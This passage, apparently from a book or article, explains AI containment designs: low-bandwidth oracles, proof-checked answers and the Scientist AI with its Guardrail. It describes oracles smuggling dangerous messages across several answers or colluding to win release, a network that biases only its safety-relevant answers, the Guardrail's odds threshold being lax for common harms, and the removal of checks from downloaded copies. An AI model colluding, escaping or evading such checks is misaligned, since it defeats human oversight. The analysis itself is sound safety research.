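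Operators can also defeat a limit on each answer themselves. Someone who wants a harmful program could ask whether its first bit is a 1, then ask about the second, and so on. A one-kilobyte program takes 8,192 questions, or less than 23 hours at one question every ten seconds. The limit is therefore not enough unless there is also a limit on the number of questions and someone checks what they are about.

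### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke developed the idea of short answers into a full design, the low-bandwidth oracle. The operators write a list of permitted answers, and the oracle can only pick from it. No answer that would get the oracle released is on the list. To allow more general answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and permitting only shorter ones. Safety then depends on people estimating this length correctly for a machine that may be much cleverer than they are.

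Unlike with the counterfactual oracle, people read the answer and act on it before the oracle receives its reward. One of the paper's examples is a list of companies, from which the oracle picks the one whose shares will do best over the next week. If that company finishes in place r, the reward is

R = (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies. With 32 companies, the best choice earns 1, the worst earns 0 and the fifth-best earns about 0.87. Because such a forecast can make itself true, Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose outcome doesn't depend on people knowing the answer, or at least questions where the best answer stays the best after people have heard it.

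The design can also handle questions that nobody can settle by looking up a fact. A funder who wants to know which research project is the most promising can fund the oracle's choice and another project drawn at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The funder's judgement of "better" may be entirely subjective. This makes the design more widely usable, but it also rewards an oracle for picking projects that impress the funder, whether or not they are good.

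The reward must depend only on the next answer. Otherwise the oracle might give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together. Using several oracles can create the same problem. In an example based on Armstrong and O'Rourke's, the water company has 1,024 pipes and wants to know which one is leaking, but it considers any answer longer than 5 bits unsafe. It could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits of the pipe's number and another for the last 5. If nobody can judge either half alone, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous 10-bit message, and both gain if the message gets them released.

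The company can avoid this by dividing the question differently. It first asks one oracle which of 32 districts has the leak, confirms the answer with flow meters, rewards the oracle, and shuts it down. It waits until then to ask a second oracle which of the 32 pipes in that district is leaking.

Restricting an oracle to a short list of answers works well against one that tries to get out, if every answer on the list is safe. It protects much less against an oracle that is wrong or an operator who means harm.

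### Answers a machine can check

For some questions, people can rule out a false "yes" by requiring a formal proof. Every step in such a proof follows from axioms or earlier steps by fixed rules, so a program called a proof checker can test each one. As Sarma and Hay note, checking a proof often takes much less computing than finding it. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why, so nobody has to trust the author. Much of the mathematics that AI systems produced in 2026 came with proofs of this kind.

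One of Sarma and Hay's examples is the claim that n⁵ ≤ 5ⁿ for every whole number n from 5 upwards, which can be proved by induction. When n = 5, both sides equal 5⁵. Going from n to n + 1 multiplies the right side by 5 and the left side by (1 + 1/n)⁵, which is at most 1.2⁵, or about 2.49. So if the claim holds for one number, it also holds for the next.

Suppose an oracle supplies the proof of a claim that the operators wrote. The checker examines the proof, and people see only its verdict. The proof may be a million characters long and could contain many hidden messages, but no person would read them. The verdict carries a single bit, and it can't be a false "yes" as long as the checker works correctly.

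The oracle can still withhold a proof, so the operators can't treat a missing proof as evidence that the claim is false. This arrangement would also have a drawback for mathematicians, who usually want to read a proof to learn why a theorem is true.

Verification guarantees only that the claim as written follows from the axioms, and people may have meant something else. For example, the inequality above fails at n = 3, where 3⁵ is 243 and 5³ is 125, so the proof doesn't help an engineer who needs the inequality to hold for small numbers. A true theorem can also be dangerous. Thieves could use a correct proof that a certain method quickly breaks a widely used cipher.

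Ordinary mathematical software gives weaker assurance. Sarma and Hay describe a computer algebra system that gives the integral of xⁿ as xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1), without warning that this fails for n = −1, where the answer is ln x. In another case, the software gave x = 1 as the solution of an equation that is undefined at that point, because one part of the program had simplified a fraction before another part solved the equation. If a proof relies on software like this without checking its results, one such error can make the proof wrong.

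Most questions have no checker. Whether a new pipe coating will make people ill depends on facts about the coating and the human body that can't be derived from mathematical axioms. Software is an intermediate case. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but Sarma and Hay note that such proofs are often harder to construct than the program itself, so companies mostly reserve them for exceptional cases. AI may make the proofs much easier to construct, but somebody still has to write a specification that excludes everything the customer would regard as harm, and nobody knows how to do that for an assistant that answers people's email, for example.

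### A system that only estimates probabilities

Where no checker exists, people need another reason to trust the answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) tries to provide one by proposing a design called Scientist AI. The paper argues that an AI needs three properties to be a dangerous agent: intelligence, ways to affect the world, and goals, meaning a preference for some outcomes over others. Short answers and locked rooms limit the ways an AI can affect the world. The Scientist AI is also limited in this way, since it only outputs probabilities, but it is mainly designed to have no goals.

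The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, each made up of statements about causes and effects. An inference machine uses these theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is correct. Bengio and colleagues compare the world model to the rules of Go, which fit on a page, and the inference machine to the large neural network needed to play well. The world model can also generate artificial examples, so the inference machine can train on situations that are rare in real data.

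The system doesn't settle on one theory. It weights each theory T by how short it is and how well it explains the data D:

P(T | D) ∝ 2^(−length of T in bits) × P(D | T).

It then averages the theories' predictions using those weights:

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D), summed over all theories T.

Suppose the water company asks whether the new pipe coating will contaminate the water. According to theory A, the coating is inert. According to theory B, it slowly dissolves in warm water. Theory B takes two more bits to state, so it starts with a quarter of A's weight. The measurements so far had a probability of 0.1 if A is true and 0.3 if B is true. The weights are then 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 and 1 × 0.3 = 0.3, or about 57% and 43%. If the risk of contamination is 1% under A and 30% under B, the system should report

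0.57 × 1% + 0.43 × 30% ≈ 13%.

A system that adopted the more likely theory would report 1%, and the company might go ahead. Bengio and colleagues point out that ordinary training makes this kind of overconfidence common, because a network can do equally well by relying on only one of several good explanations.

A well-posed question has only one correct probability, given the data and the starting weights. A perfectly trained system would give that probability, so it could not choose an answer for its effect on readers. Real training only approximates the correct probability, though Bengio and colleagues expect it to get closer with more computing power.

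A language model, by contrast, learns to predict what people would write, including lies, flattery and attempts at self-preservation. In their 2026 follow-up, Bengio and colleagues propose separating claims from facts before training. If a manufacturer writes in a brochure that its coating is safe, the training data record only that it wrote this, where and when. The coating's safety becomes an unknown that might explain why the manufacturer made the claim, but a wish to sell coatings might explain it too. The operators can then ask whether the coating is safe rather than what a manufacturer would write about it.

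### How goals could come back

The simplest way to turn a Scientist AI into an agent is to build one around it, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025. A user lists the possible actions, asks how likely each one is to achieve some goal, carries out the best one and reports the result. In symbols, the next action is the a that maximises

P(goal | a, everything observed so far).

A short program can repeat this in a loop. The Scientist AI still only estimates probabilities and has no preference about the goal, but the combined system is no longer text-only and pursues that goal as any other agent would. A user might build such a loop without realising that it creates an agent.

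Goals could also emerge inside the system. If a question contains contradictory conditions, no single probability is correct, so the system can choose its answer. It may have a similar choice when its forecasts influence events. Unfinished training leaves errors, which might happen to favour some outcomes over others. Bengio and colleagues also planned to fine-tune an existing frontier model into a safety filter as a short-term measure. The filter could inherit any goals the model had picked up from imitating people.

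The 2026 design is meant to keep any goals where people can inspect them. Its Predictor estimates probabilities and keeps no memory between questions. The Scaffold, ordinary program code around the Predictor, selects which questions to ask and which answers to release, following written rules that people can audit. If several forecasts would each be self-fulfilling, the Scaffold chooses among them, although Heitzig's set-valued answers could replace that choice with a fixed rule.

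The Scaffold also contains a Guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it asks the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the system releases the answer (p₁) and if it withholds it (p₀). It withholds the answer if

ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) ≥ α,

where the designers choose the threshold α. Suppose α is 0.5. An answer that raises the risk of harm from 1% to 2% scores 0.70, so the Guardrail withholds it. An answer that raises the risk from 40% to 50% scores only 0.41, so the Guardrail releases it, although it adds ten times as many percentage points. Because the rule compares odds, a threshold that seems cautious for rare harms can be lax for common ones.

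### What the 2026 proof covers

The safety argument depends on how developers train the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues require that training never reward it for what happens after people use its answers. Developers train it on a fixed dataset and may not choose between two versions by comparing their results in actual use. They can add later observations to a future version's dataset, but only as ordinary records.

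Under further assumptions, they prove that

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

To define R, the paper groups all possible Predictors by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. As an invented example, if R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion. The paper gives reasons to expect both quantities to be small but does not measure them in a real system.

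The case for a small R is that a major plan to cause harm would need many coordinated errors. Suppose a plan works only if the Predictor wrongly rates 40 different steps as safe, and each step has a 10% chance of being wrongly rated through random error. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 40 occur is 10⁻⁴⁰. But if the plan needs only one wrong rating, the chance is 10%. Bengio and colleagues therefore leave isolated honest mistakes outside their guarantee, so it would not cover the manager who switches off disinfection after one wrong "yes".

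Errors that share a cause are also much more likely to occur together than this calculation suggests. For example, a network might develop an internal process that pursues a goal, gives reasonable explanations for most answers, and biases only the answers that matter for safety. The design counters this by making the system state its reasoning as claims whose probabilities must be consistent with each other. This would expose many false explanations. But Bengio and colleagues concede that a network may contain knowledge it cannot express in words, and that they have not fully solved this problem.

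### Whether people would use it

So far, the Scientist AI is mostly a research plan. In 2025, its proposers wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet tried the necessary methods at the scale of frontier models. The 2026 paper specifies what separating claims from facts must achieve but gives no finished procedure for doing it. It also rules out starting from an existing language model, so a developer could not build on its most expensive training runs. Outsiders would also struggle to confirm from the system's answers that the developer had followed the training rules.

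Many customers also want a letter, a working program or a booked flight rather than a probability. A Scientist AI can help with some of these indirectly, if another program proposes candidates for it to evaluate. This suits research well. A chemist could generate thousands of molecules, ask how likely each one is to bind to a certain protein, and test the most promising in the laboratory. But a Scientist AI is a poor substitute for an agent when the task is booking a flight, and its developers would face the same commercial pressure to add tools that chatbot developers did.

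Bengio and colleagues expect companies to build agents anyway, so they also propose using the Scientist AI to check them. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor could forecast the consequences, and the surrounding program could block the patch if the risk were too high. This arrangement gives up the text-only restriction, but it provides a reviewer that doesn't become less attentive after 400 requests. *AI Safety* also recommends independent verification and operational controls, because a forecast prevents harm only if another part of the system acts on it.

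The 2025 paper requires the checking system to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, since a more capable agent might find ways around it. If checking an action takes as much computing as proposing it, the check doubles the cost of running the agent, and a competitor that skips the check can charge less.

The Guardrail also protects people only while it is switched on. A company that runs the Predictor on its own computers can put every question through the check, but someone with a downloaded copy can delete it. The 2026 guarantee does not cover deliberate misuse or agents that people build around the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that technical measures would not be enough for those risks without laws, regulation and international treaties.
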